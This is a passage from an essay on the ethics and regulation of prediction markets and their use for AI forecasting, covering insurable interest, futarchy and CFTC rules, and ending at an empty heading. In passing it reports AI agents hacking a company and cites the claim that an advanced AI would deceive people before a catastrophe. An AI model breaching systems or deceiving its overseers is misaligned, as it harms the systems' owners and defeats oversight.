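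Or the offence could itself be a harm. Several French towns banned dwarf tossing, in which customers pay to throw a small person. A man who made his living from it took his case to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, arguing that dignity consists in having a job. The committee sided with France, and Roth interprets the decision as treating the loss of human dignity as a harm to everyone. But a harm to everyone is an effect, and people who count it have to weigh it against the benefits, so opponents who say that death bets are wrong whatever their effects can't rely on it.

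The usual reply to arguments from disgust is weaker for bets on death than for kidney sales. Roth quotes supporters of kidney sales who wrote that the feelings of the rich and healthy cannot justify taking away the only hope of the dying. Banning bets on death would not cause anyone to die, unless the forecasts would have saved lives.

### What life insurance adds

Sandel said in a lecture that the line between gambling and insurance "has always been unstable", according to The Daily Princetonian's *Sandel talks morality of life insurance* (2013), and the history of life insurance supports this. *Society's commodification of life immoral* (2013), a Daily Utah Chronicle report on another of his lectures, describes people meeting in a London tavern in the 18th century to bet on whether departing ships and their crews would arrive safely. SuperSummary, a study guide to his book, describes people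 insuring ships they did not own in the hope that they would sink. In 1765, people bet on whether a group of German refugees would live or die.

Parliament restricted these bets in the Life Assurance Act of 1774, also known as the Gambling Act. The Act required anyone who insured a life to have an insurable interest, meaning a loss of their own that the death would cause, and it limited the payout to the value of that interest. A lender could insure the life of a man who owed him money, up to the size of the debt. A stranger with nothing to lose from the death could not insure the same man at all, even for the same premium and payout.

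Accepting life insurance does not by itself commit someone to accepting bets on death, because a widow who collects on her husband's policy is replacing income she has lost, while a stranger who bets on his death has lost nothing. But the history of life insurance is a reason to doubt that disgust is a reliable guide. Roth writes that in the early 1800s life insurance had to overcome repugnance, because it seemed to involve putting a price on your life and betting on the date of your death.

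The rule also had a partly practical reason. In *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911), a US Supreme Court case that Roth quotes, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that insuring a life in which one has no interest creates "a sinister counter interest in having the life come to an end". Holmes was describing a motive for murder, though "sinister" also sounds like a moral judgment. He still ruled in favour of a doctor who had bought a patient's policy, because the patient had insured his own life in good faith and was entitled to sell the policy. That decision left room for the viatical trade that Sandel objects to.

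American states later relaxed the requirement. According to *What Money Can't (Shouldn't) Buy* (2018), a blog's notes on the book, companies had long been allowed to insure their chief executives, whose deaths would cost them money, but most states did not let them insure ordinary workers until the 1980s, when the insurance industry persuaded most legislatures to allow it. By the 1990s, major companies were putting millions into what the trade calls "janitors insurance", partly for the tax advantages. When a janitor dies, the company has to find and train a replacement, but if the payout is far larger than that cost, the company gains from the death of someone whose safety at work is its responsibility.

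### Four AI contracts

The arguments apply very unevenly to AI, as a comparison of four possible contracts shows.

| Contract pays if | Wrong attitude to victims | Gain from others' disaster | Wrong for a government to offer | Likely to cause disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company releases a model by a set date | No | No | No | No |
| A company pauses training | No | Rarely | No | No |
| An AI agent breaks into a computer system | Depends on the victims | Yes | Arguably | Some |
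| An AI system causes deaths | Yes | Yes | Yes | A great deal |

A bet on a model's release date does not depend on anyone being harmed. Someone who thinks the model is dangerous may regret its release, but the contract pays the same whether the model turns out well or badly. A trader who bought Yes on Anthropic's pause in October was in effect hoping that the company would become more cautious. If an accident had forced the pause, she might have gained from bad news, but the contract would have paid on the company's response. Chip suppliers might have lost money, as they do whenever a customer cuts its orders.

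A contract on a breach is different because it pays out when somebody is harmed. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the immediate victim was a technology company, and nobody owes a company the kind of concern they owe a dying man. If an agent shut down a hospital's systems, Sandel's argument would apply in full to the patients. The principle against gaining from disaster covers both cases. The reply that appeals to short selling also applies to both, since traders can already bet against the shares of a listed company they expect hackers to attack.

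All four arguments apply to contracts on deaths. Suppose an exchange listed a contract that paid if AI systems killed at least 100 people by the end of the year. The distinction between undertakers and viatical investors does not excuse this contract, even though nobody knows who the victims will be, because an undertaker makes his living from deaths that will happen anyway, while the holder of this contract needs deaths that might not happen. The victims could also become identifiable. If 99 people had died by late December and another was in intensive care, every trader with a Yes position would profit from that patient's death before New Year.

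### Company staff and people with something to lose

Suppose an engineer at an AI company bets on a prediction market that her own company's agent will cause a breach. She uses only public information and works as hard as ever to prevent the breach. Something still seems wrong with her bet. A patient who learned that his surgeon had bet on his death would want another surgeon, even if he was sure she would do her best.

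This objection depends on a duty the engineer has accepted, so even someone who sees nothing wrong with death contracts in general can agree with it. It also applies no matter who the victim is. It does not apply to her colleague in marketing who bets on a release date, because no one is relying on him to prevent a release.

She might answer that she is protecting herself. If a serious breach would cut the value of her shares in the company by $50,000, she has something like an insurable interest, and a Yes position would only reduce her loss. She might add that surgeons carry liability insurance, but that insurance pays the injured patient, while her contract would pay her. It would also remove the one loss that she shares, in a small way, with the people her company has harmed.

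An outsider who hedges is in a better position. Take a small firm that would lose $10,000 if a breach put its AI supplier out of action, and suppose that Yes costs 5 cents. If the owner buys *n* contracts, her result is

with a breach: *n* − 0.05*n* − 10,000

without a breach: −0.05*n*

When *n* is 10,000, she ends up worse off by the $500 she spent on contracts whether or not there is a breach, so she has no financial reason to hope for one. If she buys 30,000 contracts, she gains $18,500 from a breach and loses $1,500 without one. Every contract beyond the first 10,000 is a bet on the harm. The 1774 Act set the same limit by capping the payout at the insured person's own loss.

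If every Yes buyer were hedging and only speculators bought No, nobody would gain overall from the harm, and the market would work much like a catastrophe bond. An exchange can't tell from an order whether the buyer is hedging. It could demand proof of a loss, as an insurer does, but then most people who thought a breach was likely couldn't buy Yes.

Ted doubted that people with property at risk would use a terrorism market to hedge. Standard contracts suit events that are easy to define, and he listed ten incidents at the Sears Tower in Chicago that might or might not count as terrorism, from a cherry bomb in a toilet to spores drifting over from an attack elsewhere. He thought owners would do better to buy insurance. One of his readers, writing as rapier, concluded that without hedgers the market would be merely speculative and therefore "wrong on every level". The journalist James Surowiecki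 replied that markets on horse races have no hedgers either and produce very good forecasts. His reply answers the moral objection only if a good forecast is enough to justify betting on people's deaths.

### The moral case in 2026

On 3 March 2026, Polymarket took bets for a few hours on when a nuclear weapon would next detonate, then removed the contract. HODL FM's *Polymarket archives nuclear detonation market* reports that the company had used a post on X, since deleted, to advertise a 22% chance of a detonation before the end of the year. Users had just been betting on American strikes on Iran, and hundreds of people had died in the fighting, according to The Daily Dot's *Polymarket quietly pulls nuclear detonation prediction market* (2026).

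The Block's *Polymarket removes nuclear detonation market after backlash* (2026) estimates that at least $650,000 was traded on the nuclear detonation contract, while 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* puts the amount close to $1 million. 404 Media noted that Polymarket also erased the contract's page, although it keeps the pages of many older bets.

The removal is weak evidence that Polymarket accepted the moral argument. The company issued no formal statement, and some of its critics were more worried about traders with secret military information. HODL FM, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that similar contracts for 2025 had drawn over $1.7 million, and those for 2023 nearly $700,000. If so, the difference in March was probably the public mood in wartime, which fits Roth's point that disgust is hard to predict.

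In Congress, Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, has made the moral case most prominently. In a March statement published by the Office of Rep. Levin (2026), he said there was "no justification for gambling on lives" and no public benefit in a market for it. The Block reported that on 19 November, the day the Senate passed his DEATH BETS Act, he complained that companies offered such contracts with no regard for national security and, far too often, for "even basic morality". His Republican co-sponsor, John Curtis of Utah, said in a press release carried by the Standard-Examiner, *Sen. Curtis applauds Senate passage of bills* (2026), that nobody should have a "financial incentive to profit from terrorism, war, or the death of another human being".

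Sponsors of a separate bill came closer to Sandel's view. *Amo, Murphy, Casar, Ansari Introduce Bicameral Bill to Ban Prediction Markets*, a press release from Rep. Amo's office, warned of a "dystopian reality in which everything in our lives is commodified".

None of these politicians relied on the moral argument alone. Schiff also said the bets let insiders profit from classified information and encouraged violence, and Curtis's "incentive" could refer to the profit itself or to what people might do for it. No senator objected when the bill passed, so apparently none wanted to defend death bets in public, but the vote doesn't show how many would condemn a bet they believed to be harmless.

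The exchanges accept part of the argument. Tarek Mansour, Kalshi's chief executive, wrote in February that Kalshi does not list markets "directly tied to death", as Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *Senate passes first-ever prediction market bill*. Kalshi did list a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office. After he was killed, it refused to pay traders who had bet that he would, because its rules excluded death, which started a dispute with customers who thought they had won. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, called contracts on conflicts a "complicated question" and defended them as a source of useful information.

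The contract closest to AI safety that Schiff mentioned in the Senate was Polymarket's on whether NASA's Artemis II mission would explode. Like a contract on an AI accident, it concerned whether engineers had made a dangerous technology safe. An engineer who doubted the rocket could have bet on an explosion to draw attention to the risk, and would have made money if the astronauts had died.

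## The view that the forecasts are worth having

Supporters of prediction markets think the information they provide is worth some distasteful bets. If engineers who doubt that a rocket is safe buy Yes on an explosion and push the price from 2 cents to 6, the flight director deciding whether to launch learns of doubts that the engineers may have been afraid to raise in a meeting.

The best-known statement of this view came in 2007, when the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Daniel Kahneman and other scholars wrote that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making", according to Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026). Arrow and 21 co-authors, including Hanson and John Ledyard, who had both worked on PAM, made the case again in the journal *Science* in 2008. They asked the CFTC to protect small-stakes markets from legal action, with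 a limit of perhaps $2,000 a year for each trader. Universities, think tanks and government agencies would run the markets, and companies could run them for their own staff. The exchanges would be non-profit and would presumably not cover sport.

Polymarket and Kalshi are very different from what Arrow's group described. Both are commercial, and Asterisk estimates that roughly 90% of the money traded on Kalshi goes on sport. Someone can therefore agree with everything the group wrote and still dislike both companies.

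### What a price adds to public statements

The economic argument goes back to Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that prices combine scattered knowledge better than any central planner can. Knowledge about AI is certainly scattered. An engineer knows that her company's new model failed a security test, a chip supplier knows that a customer has postponed an order, and a congressional aide knows which senators are wavering on a bill. Much of this is confidential. If all three trade on what they know, the price reflects it, although none of them has published anything. (Whether the engineer should be allowed to trade is a separate dispute.)

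Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) explain in *Prediction Markets* that the price in a truly efficient market is the best available predictor even if some traders are irrational, as long as rational traders make the trades that set the price. But that is a lot to assume about a contract as thinly traded as Kalshi's on a safety pause.

People who speak publicly about AI often have an interest in what others believe. A chief executive raising money wants investors to expect a lot from the next model, and a campaigner who depends on donations may want the public to be alarmed. Betting on their claims gives them a financial reason not to exaggerate. Suppose a campaigner says there is a 30% chance of a serious AI incident this year but privately thinks it is 5%, and a Yes contract that pays $1 if the incident happens costs 10 cents. If a critic dares her to buy 1,000 contracts, she pays $100 and expects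 to get back $50. If she believed her 30% figure, she would expect to get back $300. The economist Alex Tabarrok once called this kind of bet "a tax on bullshit", according to Hindustan Times' *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*.

The tax is low, though. An average loss of $50 is a small price for a television appearance, and an executive with a fortune in company shares would hardly notice it. Disciplining people like these would require much larger stakes than Arrow's group wanted or PAM allowed.

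Prices also move quickly, and anyone can read them without betting. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Polymarket's odds of US inflation reaching 2.8% had risen above 90% on news that the Iran war was escalating. Professional economists might have taken months to revise their forecasts. But a fast-moving price may only reflect news that is already public. In 2003, traders were betting on John Poindexter's departure from the Pentagon. Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that the price jumped to 96 on 12 August, the day he issued a letter suggesting that he would resign on the 29th.

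### Which decisions could change

A forecast is useful to a decision-maker only if it could change what she does. Suppose a regulator can keep an emergency team on call for a year for $2 million, and the team would prevent $40 million of damage if a serious AI incident happened. The team is worth paying for if the chance of an incident is above 2 ÷ 40, or 5%. A rise in the market price from 3 cents to 8 should therefore persuade the regulator to pay for the team, but a rise from 20 cents to 30 should not affect the decision, because the team should already be on call.

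A company deciding whether to delay a launch and add safeguards can make the same calculation, but it needs to know the risk if it launches now. A legislature needs one forecast of what will happen if it passes a bill and another of what will happen if it doesn't.

There is little sign that anyone uses AI contracts this way. In the Asterisk article, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus sorted contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket by whether they could be useful to anybody. The dozens of AI contracts, with $25 million in trading, were mostly bets on which company would have the top model on a given date, and the writer could not imagine a policymaker learning much from them. Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI, for example, settle too soon for anyone to plan around.

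Better questions might not be enough to make the forecasts useful. In 2021 Kalshi listed weekly contracts on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, as the experts had recommended. The contracts averaged $8,000 in trading, and apparently no hospital system or disease agency used them. Asterisk did find demand for contracts on the Iran war, where energy traders and shipping companies could use the odds. But a story attracts enough traders only once it is big, and a regulator would most want to hear about an AI failure before then.

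### Cowen's challenge to people who predict disaster

Tyler Cowen, an economist who writes for the blog Marginal Revolution, thinks people who expect AI to end in catastrophe should bet on it. In *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024), he describes asking them whether they were betting against the stock market. Many told him that the catastrophe would come as a complete surprise, because an advanced AI would be good at deception. Cowen replied that if share prices never fall in advance, nothing that happens in the meantime will persuade even a few more investors that the danger is real. He took this as a sign that their argument is weak.

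Cowen made the challenge more practical in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026). He told worriers to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keep the rest of their money in the market. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price. Suppose a share index stands at $100, and the right to sell it at $60 costs 50 cents, so $5,000 buys 10,000 puts. If the index falls to $40, each put is worth at least $20, and together they are worth at least $200,000. If there is no crash, the buyer has lost $5,000 on what Cowen calls a mistaken insurance policy. He thinks most of the bad scenarios include a period of panic in which the buyer could cash in.

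The post opens with a reply from the writer Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small but real chance that it kills everyone. Put options would lose money if the economy boomed, and nobody would be left to collect on them if AI killed everyone. Others do back part of their view with money. Slow Boring, a politics newsletter, reports that its author has had mostly bullish investment advice from people worried about AI safety, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. Cowen doesn't count this, because someone who is completely wrong about AI can still earn a normal return on shares.

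Cowen's challenge works well against anyone who predicts a series of worsening disasters that investors will notice. It is much weaker against someone who expects a boom and then a sudden end, since on that view she shouldn't buy puts. Other tests can also show whether people mean what they say. *You can't really bet on doom*, a LessWrong post, quotes Paul Bloom, who asked a man with such views whether he was still saving for retirement and didn't get a straight answer.

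An event contract would suit many people who worry about AI better than a put. Someone might expect AI agents to break into more computer systems while share prices keep rising. If she was right, she would lose money on puts every year but make money on a contract on serious breaches. This is probably the best argument for listing contracts on AI accidents, but worried people who bought them would be doing what Sandel objects to. In 2024 Cowen suggested sending the profits to Somalia. A trader who did so would not gain from the disaster, although she would still have bet on it.

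### An audit law with two prices

Hanson's most ambitious idea is the decision market, which prices an outcome under each of several possible decisions. He coined the term futarchy for a system of government that would adopt whichever policies the prices favoured. PAM's combined contracts were an early version of the decision market.

Suppose a legislature is considering a law that requires outside audits of AI companies. An exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if a serious AI incident happens in the year after the vote, but refunds every trade if the law fails. A second contract has the same payout but refunds every trade if the law passes. The first trades at 6 cents and the second at 10. This difference does not by itself show that the law would cut the risk by four percentage points.

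But the law may do nothing at all. Imagine that AI companies are equally likely to be cautious or reckless this year, and that traders can't tell which. Cautious companies don't mind audits, so the law has a 75% chance of passing. Reckless ones lobby hard against it and cut its chances to 25%. The risk of an incident is 4% with cautious companies and 12% with reckless ones, whether or not the law passes. Traders who understand all this will set these prices:

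if the law passes: 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 12% = 6%

if it fails: 0.25 × 4% + 0.75 × 12% = 10%

The whole gap comes from what the vote reveals about the companies. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post by Anders_H, compares the problem to confounding in medical studies, where a common cause makes two things correlate although neither causes the other.

The error can also hide a good law. Suppose the law halves the risk of an incident, but a minor accident before the vote may raise alarm. After an accident, the risk for the coming year is 16% without the law and 8% with it, and the law has an 80% chance of passing. Without one, the risk is 4% or 2%, and the law has a 20% chance. If an accident is as likely as not, the prices before anyone knows are

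if the law passes: 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 2% = 6.8%

if it fails: 0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 4% = 6.4%

A law that halves the danger now looks slightly harmful, because legislators tend to pass it when things are already going wrong.

The blogger Dynomight calls this futarchy's fundamental flaw in a 2025 post of the same name. Basing the decision on the prices doesn't necessarily remove the flaw. In one of the post's examples, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and otherwise always lands tails. Traders buy contracts on heads for each coin. The organiser flips the coin with the higher price and refunds all bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but if traders will learn the truth about B before the market closes, an early buyer of B has little chance of losing money. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and she collects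 $1. If it always lands tails, she gets her money back.

Bolton Bailey ran this as an experiment, revealing the truth about coin B a day before trading closed. Traders first bid its price far above coin A's, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were right by the close. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the early prices were badly biased. He says this happens when new information comes out after traders set a price and someone uses that information to decide, and he advises against doing this.

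With the audit law, for example, if traders learned just before the vote that the companies were cautious, both contracts would trade at 4 cents, and if they learned that the companies were reckless, both would trade at 12 cents. Either way, the prices would correctly show that the law has no effect. So Hanson recommends announcing exactly when the decision will happen, measuring prices just before it, and allowing trades by people who know what the decision-makers know. For the audit law, that could mean letting legislators' staff bet on AI accidents.

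### Deciding at random, and what it costs

Another remedy is to leave some decisions to chance. In Overcoming Bias' *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson imagines a decision-maker who rolls two dice and, if both show one, flips a coin to choose the policy. Traders would price only what happens in that case. Since neither lobbying nor alarm can affect a coin flip, the gap between the prices for the two options would reflect the policy's effect. But two ones come up on average once in 36 rolls, so the exchange would refund nearly every trade, and few people would bother to study the question.

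Hanson's milder version randomly rejects about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go through. If the audit law really lowers the risk from 10% to 6%, this adds 0.05 × 4, or 0.2 percentage points, to the expected risk. Over 500 such decisions, that would mean one extra serious incident on average. A reader of the post asked whether the contract would have to depend on the rejection being random. It probably would, because otherwise its price would mix random rejections with ordinary ones, and the ordinary ones cause the problem. If it did, the exchange would again refund most of the trades.

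The political damage could be worse for a legislature, which would have to tell the victims of an incident that it had thought the law would protect them but had dropped it because of a random draw. A regulator with hundreds of small decisions to make, such as which companies to audit first, could use chance more easily.

The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm identified another problem, which even perfect timing does not solve. According to Brown and McCormick's summary in *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), a fully informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit in certain decision markets by getting the worse option chosen.

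Suppose the legislature promises to choose whichever option has the lower incident price when trading closes. A trader knows that the 6-cent price for passing the law is right, but that the 12-cent price for rejecting it is too high because the true risk is 8%. Passing the law is still the better choice. If she corrects the second price, the law passes and the exchange refunds her trades, so she earns nothing.

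So she also buys Yes on the first contract until its price reaches 9 cents. Rejecting the law now looks safer, and the legislature rejects it. The exchange refunds her misleading trades, but the trades she made to correct the other price stand. If she bought 1,000 No positions on that second contract at an average of 90 cents, each is worth 92 cents on average, so she expects to gain $20. The public faces an 8% risk instead of 6%. The trick fails if other traders push the first price back down before the close. But an AI company that wanted to avoid audits would have a much stronger incentive to try it than a $20 profit.

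Choosing at random can remove this incentive too. If there is a 5% chance that the law passes anyway, the trader's misleading bets will sometimes count, and the exchange can multiply the gains and losses by 20 when they do. On average, lying then costs her as much as if the law were certain to pass. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, note that researchers have proved that well-designed decision markets can reward honest forecasts as ordinary prediction markets do. But the decision-maker must sometimes choose an option that the forecasts show to be worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out. Traders would also need enough money to cover losses 20 times the usual size.

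Dynomight still wants more of these markets, but would treat their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read sceptically. That approach seems right for markets on an AI law. A legislature could learn from the two prices what traders expect to happen, but it would need other evidence to learn what effect the law would have.

### Forecasts that nobody has to bet on

If prediction markets are valued for their forecasts, it matters whether getting those forecasts requires betting. Metaculus, which takes no bets, has published thousands of well-calibrated forecasts over more than ten years, according to Asterisk, meaning that events it put at 70% happened about 70% of the time. Manifold uses play money, which also lets people ask about AI accidents without anyone winning cash when one happens.

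An organiser can also pay a panel of experts a fee plus a bonus for accuracy, and the bonus is morally different from a bet. A common scoring method squares the gap between the forecast and the result, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. A forecaster who puts an incident at 10% gets a penalty of 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. She earns more if nobody gets hurt, whereas someone who bought Yes at 10 cents gains from the incident. But a contest with a prize for the best score brings back the problem of gaining from harm. If her only rival said 3%, she wins only if the incident happens.

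Advocates of real-money markets answer that money makes people work harder and attracts those who know something others don't. This is plausible, but the argument is strongest where someone would be trading on an employer's secrets. It isn't clear that money improves forecasts based on public information. Asterisk could not compare the real-money exchanges with Metaculus and Manifold because too few of their questions overlapped, and it noted that the exchanges had not shown they were more accurate.

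Betting with money also creates problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, says that bettors on distant questions have to lock up their capital until the answer is known, and that people with stakes in AI companies may want to distort prices. Alternatives to markets have limits too. The review describes a tournament on existential risk in which expert and generalist forecasters discussed AI for months and still disagreed substantially. A market would have produced a single price, which is easier to quote, but a regulator may find it more useful to know that two well-informed groups disagree.

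Officials may ignore good forecasts wherever they come from, and this is the harder problem for both sides. Asterisk's author says that Metaculus has had "minimal institutional impact", and paying forecasters more wouldn't obviously change that. The author, who runs FutureSearch, a company that provides AI forecasters, expects people to get their forecasts from chatbots instead. FutureSearch entered AI systems in a play-money market in January 2024 and says they beat most of the human traders. A chatbot can explain its estimate, and nobody has to bet on a disaster to get one, but the estimate won't reflect a failed test that a company has kept secret.

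In *How Markets Price Reality*, a report from a Canadian policy institute, Ugalde (2026) recommends public investment in forecasting without speculation. For most questions about AI, this looks like the better first step, because it avoids the moral drawbacks of speculation and nobody has shown that it would produce worse forecasts.

### Who wants these markets for AI?

Recent calls for markets in AI governance are more modest than futarchy. *Proposal: liquid prediction markets for AI forecasting*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, said that Polymarket had only about 25 AI contracts, most of them uninteresting. Polymarket pays people to keep offers to buy and sell open so that others can trade easily. It was paying $5 a day for this on a contract about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post proposed letting outside donors increase such payments, and reported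 discussing the idea with a member of Polymarket's team. The proposal would improve forecasts of AI progress without requiring anyone to base a decision on them.

*AI Governance through Markets* (2025) is about insurance, auditing and procurement, though its title suggests something closer to Hanson's idea. An insurer that charges careless AI companies more gives them a reason to be careful, without strangers betting on an accident. But many insurers don't want the business. Hindustan Times reported that an organisation that writes standard policies had released a template excluding damage caused by generative AI from a wide range of claims.

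The blogger Scott Alexander had predicted that large prediction markets would revolutionise society, but in January 2026 he admitted that he did not feel they had. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, he listed questions he would still like markets to answer, including whether AI will be misaligned and whether selling American chips to China will help it win the AI race. He conceded that some of his questions were too distant or too hard to settle, and that exchanges had little reason to fix this while they made so much money from sports betting.

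Some people read the existing prices for signs about policy. *Yes, fear of self-improving AI might actually lead to a slowdown*, a post in the newsletter Faster, Please!, suggested that prediction markets could be showing signs of a slowdown, although its writer had previously doubted that governments would do much to delay AI. But apparently nobody has published a plan for a decision market on a particular AI bill, with rules for what counts as an incident and a legislature willing to decide even one vote in twenty at random.

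## The view that some contracts should be barred and the rest regulated

Someone can value the forecasts from prediction markets and still want to stop an exchange from listing a contract on an assassination. People who hold this middle view judge each contract separately, by how useful its price or payout would be, how easily an insider or a manipulator could abuse it, and how much harm it would reward.

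A contract on July rainfall in Kansas does well on all three counts. A farmer can use it to cover a lost harvest, nobody controls the weather, and nobody can win by hurting anyone. A contract on whether a particular striker breaks his leg on Saturday does badly, because hardly anyone needs to insure against it and any defender on the other team could cause it. AI contracts tend to do well on some counts and badly on others. A small firm that depends on an AI supplier could use a contract on security breaches to cover its losses, but an engineer able to cause a breach could profit from the same contract.

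The principle leaves open who should apply it. Congress can ban certain subjects, a regulator can decide case by case, or exchanges can police themselves. The United States relies mostly on the regulator, the CFTC, which rewrote its rules in 2026.

### The Special Rule and the 2011 regulation

The CFTC's authority comes from the Commodity Exchange Act. The Act's definition of a commodity excludes little besides onions and film box-office receipts, as the agency noted in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (CFTC, 2026), its June proposal for new rules. Trading on registered prediction markets exceeded $25 billion in 2025. An exchange can usually list a contract without permission by certifying for itself that the contract is legal, so the CFTC mostly decides whether to stop contracts that are already trading.

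In 2010 Congress gave the CFTC the power to bar some contracts under what is known as the Special Rule. Mondaq's *Rewriting the Rulebook* says the rule covers contracts that involve activity unlawful under any federal or state law, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or any similar activity that the CFTC adds by regulation. The CFTC "may determine" that such a contract is contrary to the public interest. If it does, no registered exchange can list the contract.

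The CFTC's 2011 regulation was stricter than the statute. The law firm Milbank points out in *CFTC Proposes a Comprehensive Framework for Prediction Markets* (2026) that under the regulation, an exchange "shall not list for trading" a contract involving any of five named activities. Another law firm, Cahill (2026), notes that the regulation did not define these activities or specifically require the public interest analysis that the statute calls for. An exchange therefore could not be sure whether it broke the regulation by listing a contract on war, or only by keeping the contract listed after the CFTC had found it harmful.

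In 2023 Kalshi wanted to list contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The CFTC refused, partly because it defined gaming to include "staking something of value on the outcome of a contest of others", according to Mondaq's *Fight Over Political Event Futures Contracts Remains Contentious*. Under that definition, a bet on an election counted as gaming. The agency also found the economic effects of an election "too diffuse and unpredictable" for anyone to hedge them with such a contract. A federal judge overturned the decision in 2024.

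By then the CFTC had proposed going further and banning contracts on elections, awards and games altogether. Its three Democratic commissioners outvoted their two colleagues to issue the proposal in May 2024. Rostin Behnam, then the chairman, said election contracts would make the agency "an election cop", as CoinDesk's *U.S. CFTC Proposes Ban on Political Event Contracts* (2024) reported. His successor, Michael Selig, withdrew the proposal in February 2026 and published a very different one in June.

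### The rule of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved the final version of Selig's rule. It takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, so no earlier than February 2027.

CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes a two-step inquiry. The CFTC first asks whether a contract involves an activity on the statute's list. If it doesn't, the Special Rule gives the agency no ground for a ban. If it does, the CFTC can ban the contract only if it also finds the contract contrary to the public interest.

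Whether the CFTC can review a contract depends largely on whether the contract "involves" an activity such as war. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, explains that a contract now involves an activity only if its settlement depends on something that happens in that activity, on the activity's extent, or on a contingency within it. A contract on the date of a ceasefire therefore involves war, and the CFTC can review it. A contract on whether a central bank will raise interest rates during a war does not involve war, though closely related to it, because it pays on interest rates.

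The new definition of gaming reverses the CFTC's 2023 position. The Block quotes the agency's view that a "wagering- or gambling-centered definition of gaming is overbroad". Gaming now refers to the activity being bet on rather than the bet itself, and covers activities that people engage in for recreation or entertainment, under established rules, with measurable outcomes that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. Under the Special Rule, the CFTC can therefore review a contract on a football match but not one on an election.

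For the second step, EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) gives the factors that the agency will consider together:

- the contract's value for hedging and for discovering prices
- weaknesses in the way it settles
- the risk that someone manipulates it or disrupts the market
- the possible misuse of confidential information
- the strain it puts on the exchange's compliance systems

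These factors cover usefulness and abuse quite well, but none of them is about whether it is wrong to profit from someone's death, which was Sandel's concern. Even so, the CFTC expects to reject contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war in "the overwhelming majority of cases". In June, Selig gave practical reasons for being wary of them, according to Mondo Visione, a financial news service. People might trade to mislead the public and the national security agencies, and reliable information is so scarce during such events that it would often be unclear who had won. Someone who agrees with Sandel would get the bans she wants on war contracts, but not for the reason she thinks most important.

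Most sports contracts can stay. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* reports that the CFTC has concerns about contracts on athletes' injuries, sport played by minors and violence among participants, and will probably block them. The CFTC also distinguishes a broad outcome, such as who wins a match, from a single action by one player, which is easier to rig.

States argue that sports contracts are gambling and therefore theirs to regulate. Federal appeals courts have split on the issue. According to National Law Review's *CFTC Draws the Line Between Event Contracts and "Casino-Style Gambling Products"*, the Third Circuit found that the contracts before it probably fall under federal derivatives law, while the Sixth and Ninth Circuits found that theirs probably don't. The Supreme Court may have to decide, and its reasoning could matter for AI contracts too,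 although a company's product launch has much clearer economic consequences than a basketball game.

### What regulating the rest involves

An exchange's ordinary duties still apply to contracts that are not barred under the Special Rule, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine stresses in *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026). In March 2026 CFTC staff reminded exchanges that they must monitor trading in real time and list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, according to National Law Review's *Game Plan or Game Changer?* (2026). These duties apply to contracts on every subject, including those that Congress left off its list.

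On 23 November 2026 the agency also finished a rule on reporting data about event contracts. Exchanges had previously handled this reporting under staff letters promising not to take action against them. Tupikova (2026) reports in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* that the first requirements apply from 29 January 2027 and that exchanges will have to collect data on who their traders are. The data includes traders' occupations and employers. Other requirements start later, some a year after publication, according to National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* (2026).

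Employers' names could be very useful for AI contracts, because an exchange that knows where its customers work can keep Anthropic's employees out of contracts on Anthropic. Kalshi's contract on a training pause bars the four AI companies' staff only if they hold material non-public information. But its proposed contracts on control of Congress excluded members of Congress, candidates, congressional staff and employees of parties and polling organisations, whether or not they knew anything useful.

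The data has obvious limits. An engineer can lie about her job or ask her brother to trade, and someone who changed employers last month may still know the launch schedule. A market surveillance team might nonetheless notice that six of the ten largest holders of No positions on a pause work for the company in question, which it could not have seen from the orders alone. (Prosecutors have already brought insider trading cases over event contracts, and AI companies have their own policies.)

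Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap. A 2010 law entitles a person who reports a violation to between 10% and 30% of the money the CFTC collects, but only if the penalties exceed $1 million. If an engineer makes $8,000 by trading ahead of a training pause, the penalties are unlikely to exceed $1 million, so a colleague who reports him would risk her job with little chance of an award. A bill in Congress to reward whistleblowers would therefore help most with AI contracts if it also paid awards in small cases.

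Other rules would protect customers from the exchanges. According to Gayed, the CFTC proposed restrictions on 3 December on undisclosed influencer promotions, "risk-free" bonuses and credit card deposits. These may keep some people from losing money they can't afford to lose, but they don't address trading by people who know of a security breach before the public does.

### The DEATH BETS Act

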